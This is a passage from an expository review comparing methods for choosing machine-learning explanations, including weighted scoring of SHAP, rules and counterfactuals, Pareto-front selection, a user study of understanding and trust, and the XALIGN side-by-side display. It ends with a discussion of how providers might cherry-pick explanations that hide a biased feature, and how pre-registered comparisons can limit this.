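- User = 0.6 × comprehensibility + 0.4 × actionability
- Developer = 0.5 × fidelity + 0.4 × debugging value + 0.1 × efficiency

The detector can block a payment before a person reviews it. The framework therefore multiplies the compliance score by 1.15 and the user score by 1.10, capping each at 5. The total score is 0.4 × compliance + 0.4 × user + 0.2 × developer.

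| Kind of explanation | Compliance | User | Developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 5.00 | 2.86 | 3.80 | 3.90 |
| SHAP | 3.91 | 3.30 | 4.90 | 3.86 |
| Counterfactuals | 2.76 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3.80 |
| LIME | 2.76 | 4.40 | 3.50 | 3.56 |
| Similar transactions | 2.30 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 3.52 |

(The paper gives SHAP 4.70 for developers and a total of 3.82 because of a mistake in the addition. Correcting it doesn't change the order.)

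Rules get the highest total score, but extracting them takes too long for a system that must decide within 200 milliseconds. When Mestre and colleagues divide each method's total by the computation it requires, SHAP ranks first by a wide margin. They recommend SHAP for every transaction, counterfactuals for blocked payments that a customer disputes or an analyst reviews, and a weekly set of rules for auditors. That way, people with different questions don't have to rely on the same explanation.

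The ratings come from the literature and expert judgement, not from measurements, and the bank is a typical profile rather than a real one. A small change in the ratings can alter the order. If SHAP were rated 4 instead of 3 for comprehensibility, its total would be 4.13 and it would come first. The framework also led to the same recommendation for a model that predicts which employees will leave, which Mestre and colleagues take as preliminary evidence that the advice generalises. But both cases use the same formulas and largely the same ratings, so similar results were likely. The ratings also can't show that LIME fits a particular model badly or that its rules cover almost nobody.

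### Pareto fronts

One can also remove inferior candidates before choosing any weights. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front. In the invented example, SHAP and Anchors are both on the front because each scores higher than the other on at least one property. SHAP would dominate a version of LIME that scored 0.8 for faithfulness, 0.7 for stability and 0.4 for brevity, so that version could be dropped whatever the weights.

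Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* to choose among 67 heatmap variants for a skin-lesion classifier designed for small devices. They compared the variants on fidelity, stability and estimated resource use. Of the 45 variants with complete data for their clinical profile, 12 were on the front.

One of the 12 reduces the heatmap to a single value, so it highlights the whole image equally. The heatmap never changes, so its stability is a perfect 1.000, but its fidelity is only 0.05. The method stays on the front because no informative heatmap is as stable. The front therefore needs a minimum fidelity, just as a weighted sum does.

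Dehghani and colleagues then had a language model choose from the front. For the clinical profile, they instructed it to pick the variant with the highest fidelity and, in a tie, the lowest cost. These instructions already determined the choice, which was a standard heatmap with a fidelity of 0.94 and a stability of 0.82. No clinicians reviewed the choice.

Of these four approaches, only the Explainability Solution Space compares different kinds of explanation, and it relies on assigned ratings. AutoXAI, o-MEGA and the Pareto study measure their candidates on data, but each ranks only one kind of explanation. None of the four can measure whether a particular model needs a rule or a set of influence scores.

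### What recipients understand and trust

Most of these rankings also leave out the person receiving the explanation. Delaunay tested influence scores, rules and counterfactuals on 280 people recruited online, half of whom worked with a model of obesity risk and half with a model of reoffending. Each participant saw either no explanation or one of the three kinds, presented as text or as a graph. Each combination of model, explanation and format had 20 participants.

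For each of four cases, participants made a prediction, then saw the model's prediction and its explanation. They selected the features they thought the model had used and could then revise their prediction. Delaunay measured understanding by comparing the selected features with those in the explanation.

On the obesity data, the median share of the features people selected that the explanation had named was 0.9 for rules, just over 0.5 for influence scores and about 0.3 for counterfactuals. Counterfactuals did no better on this measure than showing no explanation. The kind of explanation significantly affected this share for both models.

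This measure puts counterfactuals at a disadvantage. The toy loan applicant's closest counterfactual names only income, so a participant who saw it and selected both income and savings would get a lower score despite being right about the lender. Delaunay suggests that asking people what the model would do in a changed case might suit counterfactuals better.

The display format also mattered, at least on the obesity data. People found more of the named features when influence scores and rules were shown as text, and when counterfactuals were shown as graphs. AutoXAI and o-MEGA would give a method the same score in either format.

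Participants' own sense of understanding did not correlate with how well they identified the features. Some participants who had received no explanation commented on the explanation's strengths and weaknesses. A team that chooses a method by asking users whether they understood it could therefore pick the wrong one.

The results on trust are weaker. The kind of explanation did not significantly affect participants' change in confidence, their answers to a trust questionnaire or how often they switched to the model's prediction. Graphs raised confidence more than text did, but only for the obesity model. For that model, the combination of explanation kind and display (graph or text) also affected how often participants switched.

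Delaunay nevertheless concludes that explanations increase trust, citing the results on understanding. More trust would not necessarily be good, since people should distrust wrong predictions. The participants were also not doctors or judges, who may react differently.

### Comparing explanations side by side

A practitioner can also look at several explanations together without reducing them to one number. *XALIGN* displays rules next to scores from TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME for the same random forest. It divides each feature into ranges. The colour of a range shows the average score of the test cases in it, and the size of its square shows how many of the forest's rules for the chosen class include that range. The display therefore describes the model as a whole rather than a single prediction.

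On the German credit data, all three score methods and the rules linked savings below 100 marks and longer loans to a bad credit risk. For applicants with other instalment plans, the three score methods agreed, but the rules indicated the opposite effect. Someone comparing only the score methods would have missed this conflict.

Such a conflict doesn't necessarily mean the scores are wrong, because the number of rules doesn't measure effect. A split deep in a tree adds to the count even if very few cases reach it. In a second case study, on weather data, the minimum height of a cloud event appeared in many rules for all three classes but had average scores close to zero.

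Users have to judge the agreement by eye. Three specialists tried the display, and all agreed that it would help them avoid trusting a model too much. Only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. The meteorologist, who had no background in explanation methods, found it hardest to connect the rules with the scores. Nobody has yet tested the last step of the workflow, in which experts resolve conflicts and improve the data or the model.

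### Choosing the most flattering explanation

Whoever sets up a ranking of methods can influence its result. Suppose the law forbids lenders to consider savings, and the toy lender has to explain its decision to the applicant who has all three features. Her Shapley values would reveal that the model uses savings. The lender could instead show her the rule "income and a guarantor" or the closest counterfactual, neither of which includes savings. If the lender gives brevity enough weight, the ranking will favour the rule or the counterfactual, and the lender can say that the software chose it. Cugny and colleagues warn that an explanation with few features can hide a model's bias.

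The more methods a provider tries, the more likely it is to find one that leaves an embarrassing feature off its list. If each of ten methods had an independent 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Real methods are not independent, which lowers this figure, but each has many settings to try, which raises it.

A provider can limit the problem by fixing the candidate methods, metrics and weights before seeing any explanations, and by recording everything it tries. An applicant who receives only the final explanation can't check whether the provider did this, so the record protects her only if an auditor can see it and repeat the comparison on the model.
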